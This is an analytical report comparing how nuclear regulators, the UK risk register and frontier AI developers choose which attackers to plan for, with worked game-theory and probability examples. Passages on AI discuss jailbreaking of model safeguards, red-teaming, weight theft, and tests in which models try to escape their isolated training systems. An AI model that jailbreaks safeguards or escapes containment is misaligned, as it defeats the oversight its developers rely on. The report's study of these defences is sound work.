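Leaving the resources equally divided would give the defence a 50 percent chance of holding, whatever the attacker knew. Under the recommended move, an attacker who learns the true shares will strike the weakened first site, where the defence holds only 35 percent of the time. The move therefore depends on the defender correctly judging what the attacker believes, and a regulator might reasonably refuse to let a nuclear plant rely on that judgement.

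### A bioterrorism model with a thinking attacker

Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the 2008 review of the government's bioterrorism assessment, then helped build an alternative. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) presents a model in which the defender invests before an attack, the attacker chooses how to attack, and the defender responds afterwards. Chance still determines whether the attack works as planned, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does.

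For example, suppose an attack with agent X would kill 100 people on average, and one with agent Y would kill 400. Experts think attackers would choose X 80 percent of the time. A new vaccine would cut the deaths from Y to 50.

| Method | Expected deaths per attack without the vaccine | With the vaccine | Lives saved per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 400 = 160 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 | 70 |
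| Attacker chooses the deadlier agent | 400 | 100 | 300 |

Fixed probabilities understate the danger and the vaccine's value. With the vaccine in place, the attacker switches to X, so a further improvement against Y would save nobody. In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009), Parnell likewise says of his own comparison that treating an attacker's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them.

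Parnell and colleagues demonstrated the model with notional (made-up) data, so they showed how it works but did not measure the risk of bioterrorism. They also kept a role for conventional probabilistic methods in assessing attackers' capabilities, targets' weaknesses and the consequences of an attack.

Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, proposed a simpler rule for dividing a biodefence budget: the defender chooses the investments that minimise the damage from the attacker's most damaging option. This rule requires no estimate of what attackers want, but the defender may spend heavily against an attack that nobody intends to make. Banks and colleagues likewise argue that game theory in general tends to produce pessimistic and expensive solutions, because real opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating than those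 in the models.

### When the attacker is not the one in the model

Wrong payoffs can greatly increase the defender's losses. Suppose an attack on the second target would cause the defender a loss of 300, although the attacker still values it at 80. The defender wants the attacker to choose the first target, where the loss is 100. Covering the first target 55 percent of the time seems to achieve this, because the attacker expects 45 there and 44 at the second. The defender's expected loss is then 45.

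But if the attacker actually values the second target at 85, he expects 46.75 there and switches to it. This 6 percent error in one payoff raises the defender's expected loss to 0.55 × 300, or 165. A cautious defender could instead cover the first target only a quarter of the time. This would limit the expected loss to 75 whichever target the attacker prefers, which is more than 45 but far less than 165.

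Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that game models can be very sensitive to errors of this kind, but they found ARMOR fairly robust in the cases they tried. When they quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, the best schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. However, these tests changed the police's payoffs, while the example above depends on the attacker's. They also tested ARMOR's assumption about ties by having the indifferent attacker choose at random or choose whatever hurt the police most, with similar results. Theorists are still working on the general problem, and *Pure or Unstable* (2026) examines the stability of strong Stackelberg commitments.

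Real attackers also make mistakes. A common way to allow for this is "quantal response", in which attackers usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. The probability of choosing target i is

e^(λ × gain from i) ÷ sum of e^(λ × gain) over all targets

where λ measures how consistently the attacker picks the best option. With the guard's time split evenly, the two targets offer gains of 50 and 40. An attacker with λ = 0 chooses at random. At λ = 0.1 he picks the better target 73 percent of the time, and at λ = 1 almost always.

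PROTECT was one of the first deployed systems to assume an imperfectly rational attacker. *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports experiments in which such assumptions improved the defenders' results. But λ is another number to estimate, and researchers can fit it to volunteers or fare dodgers much more easily than to terrorists. *Beyond Best Response*, published in August 2026, considers quantal strategies as protection against a wrong model of the attacker.

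In the original two-target game, the 5/9 schedule needs no such protection. The defender's expected loss is 44.4 whether the attacker is an expert or a fool, because both targets offer the same expected gain. A defender who expected a fool fixated on the first target could do better by always guarding it, but would lose 80 if the attacker turned out to be an expert.

Several attackers at once are harder to model. ARMOR's attacker types represent uncertainty about which single attacker will come, not a team that strikes in two places. If two attackers hit both targets at once, the guard can save only one and should always stand at the first, although that is the worst schedule in the first table. The defender then loses 80, compared with 88.9 under the 5/9 schedule. Rios and Rios Insua leave cases with several attackers, who might cooperate, for later work. They expect that with many uncertainties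 and types of adversary, the full calculations would become intractable without approximation.

### Why the models give no annual frequency

Some of these models let the attacker choose not to attack. In ARMOR's checkpoint game, one of two attacker types decided not to attack once the police had two checkpoints. The dog-patrol game had no such option, since all eight of the attacker's actions were attacks on a terminal.

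Whether the model predicts that the attacker will stay at home depends heavily on how much the analyst assumes he must gain for an attack to be worthwhile. If he needs at least 47 in the two-target game, he attacks when the guard splits his time evenly, which offers a gain of 50, but not under the 5/9 schedule, which offers 44.4. If he needs only 40, he attacks in both cases. An analyst who could not tell whether he needed 40 or 47 would not know whether the better schedule prevented every attack or none.

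Even a reliable probability of this kind would not be an attack frequency. The 0.75 in the air marshal example is the chance that terrorists who are considering a hijacking go ahead. To get a rate, an analyst would need

attacks per year = occasions per year when someone considers an attack × probability of going ahead

If one group considers a hijacking once every ten years, the rate is 0.075 attempts a year. If five groups each consider one every year, the rate is 3.75, or 50 times as high. The first term depends on how many people join such groups and what they are angry about, and none of the models described here includes these factors.

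Some models leave out the decision to attack. *Security risk assessment of projects in high-risk areas* describes a game for estimating the chance of losing a target if terrorists attack it with given resources. This probability is conditional on an attack, like the one engineers calculate for a nuclear plant against its design basis threat. The game adds a way to decide how the defender should divide resources, given that the attacker will respond to that decision.

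The guard's best schedule does not depend on the missing attack rate. If attacks came twice as often, yearly losses from attacks would double under every schedule, and 5/9 would still be the best. But the rate does affect whether the guard is worth hiring at all, as it did for the air marshals.

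## How does the UK rank malicious risks alongside floods and pandemics?

The UK government scores each serious risk for likelihood and impact, and plots attacks and accidents on the same chart. For an attack, analysts judge what the attackers want to do, what they can do and how vulnerable their targets are, and turn these judgements into a percentage likelihood. Officials use the scores to plan for emergencies, not to decide how much risk is acceptable.

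The chart appears in the National Risk Register, whose latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on July 14. The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document for government departments and local emergency planners. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, from terrorism to heatwaves, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

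### One scenario for each risk

Before scoring a risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, they assume a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill.

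The likelihood score applies to this scenario, not to every flood or outbreak, so it depends on how severe a scenario officials choose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a flood in the next five years is 20 percent for one that kills at least ten people, 3 percent for at least 100, and 0.1 percent for at least 1,000. Flooding on the same rivers could then score 4, 3 or 1 for likelihood. Officials have already made a judgement about probability when they decide which extremes to leave out, much as the NRC does when it chooses the attackers for a design basis threat.

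### The two scales

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) matches the five likelihood scores to percentages and to a "yardstick" that British intelligence analysts use to give words such as "unlikely" a fixed meaning. The 2026 edition uses the same percentages.

| Score | Chance that the scenario occurs at least once | Term on the intelligence yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Remote chance |
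| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely |
| 5 | Above 25% | From "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

Each step up the scale means the scenario is roughly five times as likely. The percentage is the chance over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over the next two for malicious risks, because threats from attackers can change much more quickly.

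To rate a scenario's impact, officials consider seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services. They score each from 0 to 5 and combine the results into one score. A scenario that kills up to eight people scores 1 for deaths, one that kills 201 to 1,000 scores 4, and anything deadlier scores 5.

### A flood and an attack with the same scores

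In the 2026 edition, river flooding and conventional attacks on infrastructure both score 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, so they are in the same cell of the chart. Officials reached the two likelihood scores in different ways.

For natural hazards such as floods, the responsible department uses data, models and expert analysis to estimate the chance of the scenario. A chance between 1 and 5 percent gets a score of 3.

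Analysts have no comparable record for the attack. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine all three into a single percentage. The published description does not include a formula, and the choice of formula could change the score considerably. Suppose analysts rate intent at 0.5, capability at 0.2 and vulnerability at 0.3 (again, invented numbers). Multiplying them gives 3 percent, which scores 3. Taking the lowest gives 20 percent, which scores 4, and taking the average gives 33 percent, which scores 5.

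The two risks in the shared cell are also assessed over different periods, five years for the flood and two for the attack. A chance of 1 to 5 percent over five years means a flood of this kind about once in 100 to 500 years, while the same chance over two years means an attack about once in 40 to 200 years. If both are at the same point in the band, the attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely as the flood in any given year. If the threat stayed constant, any attack with a two-year chance above about 2 percent would have a five-year chance above 5 percent and would move up to a score of 4.

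Readers can make the "like-for-like comparison" that the government describes only if they correct for the different periods. The shorter period for malicious risks is reasonable, since a forecast of what terrorists will do in five years' time would be little more than a guess. The government could still publish an annual figure for both kinds of risk alongside the scores.

The public score for attacks on infrastructure is also harder to interpret because it is an average. The 2025 edition describes physical attacks on gas, electricity, civil nuclear and fuel sites separately, but its chart has a single point for attacks on infrastructure. The government groups its most sensitive risks to protect national security and commercial secrets. If one attack scored 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and another scored 5 and 3, the published score would be 3 and 4, which matches neither attack.

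The 2015 edition of the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* handled this better in one respect. Officials chose a position to represent the spread of each group, and paid particular attention to impact to avoid undervaluing the most serious attacks.

In January 2025 the government lowered its likelihood rating for attacks on infrastructure from 4 to 3. It gave no reason in its table of changes, so readers cannot tell whether attackers had lost interest, defences had improved or new evidence about one type of site had lowered the average.

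### Is a plausibility score a probability under another name?

A malicious risk's rating is sometimes called a plausibility score, to distinguish it from a likelihood based on data. The government now calls both ratings likelihoods and defines both as the percentage chance that the scenario will happen at least once. By this definition, a plausibility score is a probability, and it implies an attack frequency, which regulators leave out of a design basis threat.

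The evidence is different for malicious risks. Intelligence analysts use the term "remote chance" for anything up to 5 percent, so the term doesn't show whether an attack should score 1, 2 or 3, the three lowest scores. Someone has to choose a more precise figure, even though the term covers both a 0.1 percent chance and a 4 percent chance, which is 40 times as high.

Events provide only a weak check on these figures. Suppose the register contained 20 independent attack scenarios, each with a 3 percent chance of happening within two years. The chance that none of them happened in that time would be 54 percent. If the true chance of each were only 1 percent, it would be 82 percent. Two years without an attack would therefore do little to show which estimate was right, and the attackers and defences would have changed by the next such period.

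Terrorists switching targets affects a national score less than it affects the attack frequency for a single site. If they move from one power station to another, the chance of an attack on a power station somewhere in the country may stay the same. The score could still be wrong if they switched from power stations to crowded streets, which the government counts as a separate risk.

The government acknowledges some of this uncertainty by giving each score a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the analysts' assumptions and outside events that could change the result. Each risk's individual chart shows the range as lines around the point. The main chart has no such lines, so an estimate based on a judgement about terrorists' intentions looks as certain there as one based on decades of river measurements.

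### What the reviewers wanted to change

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the report of a House of Lords select committee appointed during the Covid-19 pandemic, found the classified assessment "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". The committee, which had seen a restricted version of the assessment, thought that scoring likelihood and impact could mislead officials about which risks to prioritise, and that the method was biased against unlikely but very harmful events. It also said the government was too secretive, which kept information from local responders who needed it.

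The scales could produce such a bias. An event with a 0.1 percent chance of killing 200,000 people has an expected death toll of 200, while one with a 50 percent chance of killing 30 has an expected toll of 15. But the first event scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for deaths, while the second scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for deaths. An official who added the scores would rank the second event higher, because the top impact score has no upper limit, so 200,000 deaths score the same as 1,001.

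Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reached a related conclusion after twelve interviews with civil servants. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, he told the committee that the assessment did not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is difficult to estimate. Many malicious risks are of this kind.

The pandemic exposed a different weakness. In a debate on the report in the House of Lords (2023), the committee's chairman, Lord Arbuthnot, recalled that the government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks. But it had planned for influenza and expected a coronavirus to kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, some 211,000 had died. Officials had rightly judged a pandemic likely enough to prepare for, but they prepared for the wrong one, and a more accurate estimate of its probability would not have corrected that mistake.

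The Royal Academy of Engineering had begun its own review in January 2021, at the government's request. It examined the 2019 method and 17 case studies from industry and elsewhere, including Shell's long-term energy scenarios. The Academy's *Building resilience* advised organisations to base decisions on impact and on how well prepared they are, with "less focus on likelihood". It also recommended considering several scenarios for each risk, studying how one emergency can cause another, and reassessing a risk when circumstances change instead of at fixed intervals.

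This advice suits malicious risks well. Emergency planners can estimate how many homes would lose power after an attack on the electricity grid much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of the attack. But they still need to consider likelihood, because otherwise they would have no reason to prepare for a plausible bombing before an equally destructive but almost impossible one.

In its reply to the Lords committee in March 2022, the UK Government defended using a single method for malicious and non-malicious risks as one of the assessment's strengths. It kept the two scores but changed much of the rest. The Royal Academy of Engineering reports that the government adopted many of its recommendations for the 2021–22 assessment. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* notes that officials extended the period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five. This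 gave them a longer view of rare disasters but also created the mismatch with malicious risks. The government has since replaced its two-yearly assessment with one that it updates as evidence changes, and has added more varied scenarios.

The government also moved long-term problems, including artificial intelligence, into a separate analysis of what it calls chronic risks, because it considers probability scores less useful for them. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government already covered AI as a chronic risk, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The July edition keeps that approach, although officials must consider how AI affects the risks they do score. They note that AI can automate cyber attacks and let less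 skilled people carry them out, which would raise the attackers' capability.

### What the scores are for

Departments and local emergency services use the assessment to decide what to prepare for and how much equipment and training they need. Much of this depends on the scenario rather than its likelihood score. A hospital that plans for several days without electricity needs backup generators whether a storm, a technical fault or a bomb cuts the supply. The government therefore plans for consequences that many risks share, and maintains stockpiles and response teams it can use in different emergencies.

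Local planners adapt the scores to their own areas. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) uses the same five likelihood bands and sorts each combination of likelihood and impact into one of four classes, from low to critical. Planners using it do not need to know whether the chance of an attack is 2 or 4 percent, because both are in the same band.

A tolerance limit would require much more precision than a ranking. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 0.5 percent but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 5 percent. They can still say with confidence that the attack is less likely than a flood with a chance of 10 to 40 percent over the same period. But they could not say whether the risk met a regulator's limit of 1 percent, because it might be a twentieth of the limit or five times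 the limit.

Some errors also cancel out in a ranking. If analysts overestimate the chance of every attack by a factor of three, the order of the attacks doesn't change, but some may wrongly rank above floods or pandemics. Ranking attacks against natural hazards therefore requires more accurate estimates than ranking attacks against one another, though less accurate ones than applying a probability limit.

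In the 2026 edition, terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places score 5 for likelihood, which means a chance of more than 25 percent within two years. That is a reason for venues to train their staff and for hospitals to prepare for casualties. But a company whose licence depended on the same score would have a reason to argue for a lower one.

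## Which attackers do frontier AI developers assume?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, choose for themselves which attackers to plan for. For biological and chemical weapons, they consider attackers ranging from a novice with some scientific training to a well-funded team. For cyber attacks, they describe what a model can do without naming an attacker. They are more explicit about who might steal a model, and two developers explain why they don't plan to stop some of the most capable thieves.

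The companies publish their assumptions about attackers in their safety policies. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Each company sets capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards.

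### Novices, experts and well-funded teams

| Developer and threshold | Assumed attacker | What the model must add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, "High" | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Enough for the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the whole production process without human help |
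| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in obtaining and using a potentially catastrophic weapon |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | A substitute for a world-leading specialist |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Groups with low to medium resources | Enough help to increase the expected harm on a severe scale |
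| OpenAI, cyber, "High" | None named | Automated attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automated discovery and use of security flaws |
| OpenAI, cyber, "Critical" | None named | Working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or new attack strategies from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | None named | Enough help with major attacks to increase the expected harm on a severe scale |

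Anthropic's policy has no separate cyber threshold.

OpenAI is concerned about what it calls "novice uplift", in which a model could let people with limited scientific knowledge make dangerous weapons (Fortune, 2025). Its framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic gives the most detailed description of a stronger attacker. Its example is a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team design, produce and spread a new weapon when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. In March 2025 Anthropic had instead based a threshold on the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, so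 it has changed the attacker it assumes as well as its estimate of what models can do.

The companies measure a model's help against a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel weapons, and Google DeepMind uses a hypothetical world without generative AI. A fixed baseline prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed. If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of success by two percentage points, the total increase would be 20 points, but comparing each model with the previous one would show only two.

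### A weaker attacker can make a weaker rule

Assuming a stronger attacker makes a design basis threat stricter, because the guards have to defeat more people or better weapons. A capability threshold for a known weapon becomes less strict if the assumed attacker is weaker, because the model has to supply more of the missing skill before it reaches the threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that making a weapon takes ten difficult steps. A novice can manage two of them alone and a doctoral student can manage seven. A model can help either person with any five steps they cannot do. The novice still fails, so the model is below a threshold based on what novices can do with its help, but the student can now finish the weapon.

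OpenAI has a reason to focus on novices, because they far outnumber doctoral students and a model that can help them adds many more potential attackers. OpenAI describes the danger at this threshold as a higher "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups. But people with intermediate skills who want to make a known weapon fall between OpenAI's novice and expert categories, and they may benefit from a model before novices do.

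A capability threshold determines whether a model needs stronger safeguards, much as the "formula quantity" of nuclear material determines whether a fuel facility must defend against theft. The company still has to decide which attackers those safeguards must stop, which is what a design basis threat specifies.

Anthropic comes closest to stating which attackers safeguards should withstand. For the whole industry, it recommends that safeguards on a model that could help with known weapons be effective against individuals and relatively small teams. If a model could help with novel weapons, even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to reliably jailbreak it (get around the safeguards on what it will answer). Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons itself, but for novel weapons it commits to applying protections at least as strong as its present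 ones to more kinds of use.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and like the NRC's "high assurance", the phrase has no probability attached. The framework's suggested tests include recording how often expert testers succeed with a given amount of resources. The result would be similar to a nuclear site's P(E), but the framework does not specify the amount of resources.

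OpenAI tests dangerous capability separately, using a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and the best available supporting software. It does this to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model if the safeguards failed, much as a nuclear engineer might calculate the radiation released if attackers defeated the guards. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since attackers may later find better ways to use the same model. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework "does not discuss details of the capability evals", so outsiders cannot use it to judge how well the tests represent a novice or an expert.

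### A cyber threshold with no attacker

A cyber threshold can leave out the attacker because the attacker's skill matters less once a model can find a security flaw, write the attack and carry it out. Such a model needs only a computer and a goal, whereas someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs to obtain materials and work in a laboratory, unless machines do the work.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", its highest cyber threshold. By September 1, it had decided that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

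OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced the rewrite on August 18, eleven days after its first warning about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Many research workloads related to Astra or cyber security also remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

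OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it was certain that its model was Critical, but at that point it was still working out what protection such a model needed. Nuclear plant designers, by contrast, know what type of attacker they must defend against before they decide on the plant's layout.

The lack of a specified attacker also leaves a gap in planning the safeguards. A hospital's security staff and a criminal may ask a model to look for the same flaw. OpenAI lists identity checks and restricted access among its possible safeguards, and these work only if the company can tell the two apart. To judge whether the checks are good enough, OpenAI would have to make assumptions about the criminal's abilities, such as whether he can get a convincing false identity or take over an employee's account.

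### Who might steal a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them may be able to remove the model's safeguards. Developers describe these thieves more clearly than they describe malicious users, partly because they share a scale. In 2024 the RAND Corporation proposed five security levels for weights, each matched to a class of attacker:

1. amateurs;
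2. professionals making opportunistic attempts;
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
4. leading state agencies conducting ordinary operations;
5. the most capable state agencies conducting their top-priority operations.

RAND calls the attacker classes OC1 to OC5 and the matching security levels SL1 to SL5. Like a DBT, the scale starts from what attackers can do and does not require estimating how often they will try. Google DeepMind has adopted RAND's security goals but not its lists of controls.

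| Developer and type of model | Thieves the security should stop | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" capability | "External and internal adversaries" | Their skill and resources |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Opportunistic thieves | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced groups, roughly SL4 | Anthropic recommends this for the industry but does not promise it alone |
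| Google DeepMind, misuse thresholds | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Well-resourced states |
| Google DeepMind, full automation of its AI research | Leading state agencies, SL4 | Whether the rest of the industry will do the same |

Google DeepMind's security standard for misuse is "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The company raised its standard to this level in April, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. For models that could help with biological and similar weapons, the company argues that the people who would gain most from them are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft.

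This argument assumes that the thief and the user are the same person. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or an employee could publish them, and a person with few resources could then use them. Google DeepMind warns that a leak could be highly damaging. The extra measures in SL2+ partly answer this objection, and do so better than the company's stated reason, because they address the kinds of attackers that RAND puts in OC3.

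Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want the weights of cyber models, but considers stronger security "likely not warranted" because it would hamper innovation and because automated defences and society might adapt after a theft. The NRC is not allowed to weigh cost against security in this way when it sets adequate protection.

In May 2025, as Anthropic prepared to apply its ASL-3 security standard to its most capable models, it narrowed its own list of attackers that the standard must protect against. The list already excluded highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, and Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned that the biological and chemical danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that worked on every request was more likely than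 theft to cause this. It also reasoned that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

The small number of employees is a weaker reason to discount insider theft than it seems, because one employee could give the weights to everyone. Anthropic may be right about which danger is greater, but its comparison does not show that insider theft is unlikely enough to ignore. The nuclear DBT includes insiders, even though only a few people at a plant could do the most damage.

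Anthropic recommends much stronger safeguards once AI systems can automate its own research or dramatically accelerate AI progress. It recommends that developers then have security of roughly SL4 against outsiders and prevent even employees with the highest levels of access, explicitly including the chief executive, from gaining significant help in causing a catastrophe. Its own commitments are narrower. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic will maintain at least ASL-3 protections at both weapons thresholds whatever its competitors do, while at the research threshold it commits to pursue goals set out in a separate roadmap.

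The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. Signing is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The list must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, so each company must judge for itself whether to include states. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code and with a Californian law on frontier AI.

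### Who sets the threat and who checks it

The NRC decides which attackers a nuclear plant must defeat, and the plant's owner pays for the defence. An AI developer does both, so the people who assess the threat work for the company that will pay to defend against it. This conflict of roles is greater than the one GAO criticised at the NRC.

Each developer has internal checks. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how a model could cause harm. The company's leaders appoint the group's members, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The leaders can act without the group's advice, but a board committee oversees their decisions and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board must approve them.

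Outside reviewers have a limited role. Anthropic promises an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether it has assumed the right attackers.

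The developers also have less regular access to intelligence than the NRC's threat staff. OpenAI says it uses its own research and, where appropriate, advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government. Unlike a nuclear plant, an AI company can learn about threats by watching people try to misuse its product. This shows what its users are trying today, but it would not reveal a group preparing an attack elsewhere.

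Google DeepMind lets this kind of record affect how strong its safeguards need to be. If data suggest that few people try to misuse models at a given threshold, the safeguards "would not have to be so strong". This makes attack frequency part of the decision again, although without a number. Such data are also weak evidence about misuse of a new capability, because nobody could have misused a model at that level before one existed. OpenAI, by contrast, notes that new risks may require significant safeguards even if the harm has never occurred.

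A nuclear plant can turn to the police and the armed forces for help against attackers stronger than the DBT. None of the three AI policies makes a government agency responsible for defending against stronger attackers. Anthropic says it cannot make guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". For the most advanced models, Google DeepMind recommends SL4 only if the whole field adopts it, reasoning that one company's security does little for society if others leave similar models exposed.

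The point about other companies is sound, since attackers can switch to the least protected model just as they can switch to the least protected site. But it can also become a reason for a company to do less, whereas a nuclear plant cannot dismiss guards because a neighboring plant has fewer. Google DeepMind may count a competitor's weaker safeguards as evidence that its own model adds little risk. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards after a competitor releases a comparable model without similar protection, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

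### Who tests the safeguards

AI developers can test their safeguards far more often than a nuclear plant can stage a mock attack. They hire experts to attack the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming, and pay members of the public who report jailbreaks. Anthropic's goal for its most advanced models is for its own testers to be better at finding possible jailbreaks than all the participants in its established reward programmes combined. This standard is useful because Anthropic can compare its testers' results with those of the participants.

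But the developers have no equivalent of the NRC's standing adversary force, which attacks every plant with the capabilities in the same DBT. OpenAI arranges outside tests of its safeguards if it considers them warranted and a good tester is available. If one company's testers have a week and another's have three months, a lower success rate at the first company may reflect only the shorter test. A regulator that wanted to compare the companies would first have to specify the testers' skills, time, money and access.

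OpenAI now also uses AI models as testers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the isolated systems where it trains them. The attacker in these tests is a model that acts against instructions, not a malicious user or a thief.

### One plant, millions of users

The comparison with a nuclear plant is weakest on the number of attackers. A plant's guards protect one site and prepare for one attack at a time, whereas millions of people use a popular AI model, and many of them can try to misuse it at once with little expense or danger to themselves.

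Suppose 100 people independently try to get help with a weapon, and the safeguards stop each of them 99 percent of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If an AI service's defence stops 99 of 100 attackers and the one who succeeds publishes the method, the other 99 may succeed too. A nuclear engineer can call a defence that works 99 percent of the time excellent without knowing how often attacks occur, but whether that figure is good for an AI service depends on how many people try and whether they share what they learn.

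AI developers have more time to stop an attacker than reactor guards do. Saboteurs at a reactor may need only minutes, but someone using a model to make a biological weapon might need its help for months. In that time, the developer can detect the misuse, block the account and fix the weakness. OpenAI therefore counts monitoring as a safeguard if it stops people before they cause an unacceptable amount of harm, and it suggests measuring how quickly staff fix a new jailbreak.

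A nuclear plant can add guards when the threat grows, but adding security later does not protect model weights that have already been stolen. Guards or police may recover stolen nuclear material, but an AI company has no reliable way to find and delete every copy of a stolen model. The company may not even notice the theft, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. The thief can also keep the weights until better software makes them more useful. The company's security therefore has to be good enough for what attackers may be able to do with the model years later.

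Some developers publish a model's weights. Google DeepMind allows for this with models that reach its capability thresholds if it judges the benefits outweigh the risks. A developer that later decides it assumed too weak an attacker can strengthen the safeguards on its own service, but it cannot add them to copies that other people already run.

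## Can a numeric tolerance be set for deliberate misuse of AI?

A regulator could set a numeric tolerance for frequent misuse such as fraud, because a company can count cases and check the total against the limit. A regulator could also set a limit for a rare catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic, but nobody can yet show that a model meets it, because estimates of how many people will try and how often they will succeed are too uncertain. A limit on how often a specified attacker gets past a model's safeguards would be easier to test.

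### The case for numbers

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that AI developers should decide in advance how much risk they will accept. Unlike a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, a risk threshold states how likely a given amount of harm may be. For example, a company might rule that its model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

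One reason to prefer risk thresholds is that danger depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society is prepared, as well as on what the model can do. Risk thresholds also let a company express biological and cyber risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget consistently. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company that has just trained an expensive model to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

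The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adopts part of this idea. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must define measurable risk tiers in advance and release a model only when all its systemic risks are acceptable. This prevents a company from moving its limit just before a release. But the tiers describe model capabilities, and each company chooses the level of risk it will accept, so the limit can differ between companies.

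Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Their main reason is that AI risk estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. The NRC used its accident goals in a similar way in 1983, to guide its rules rather than as binding limits.

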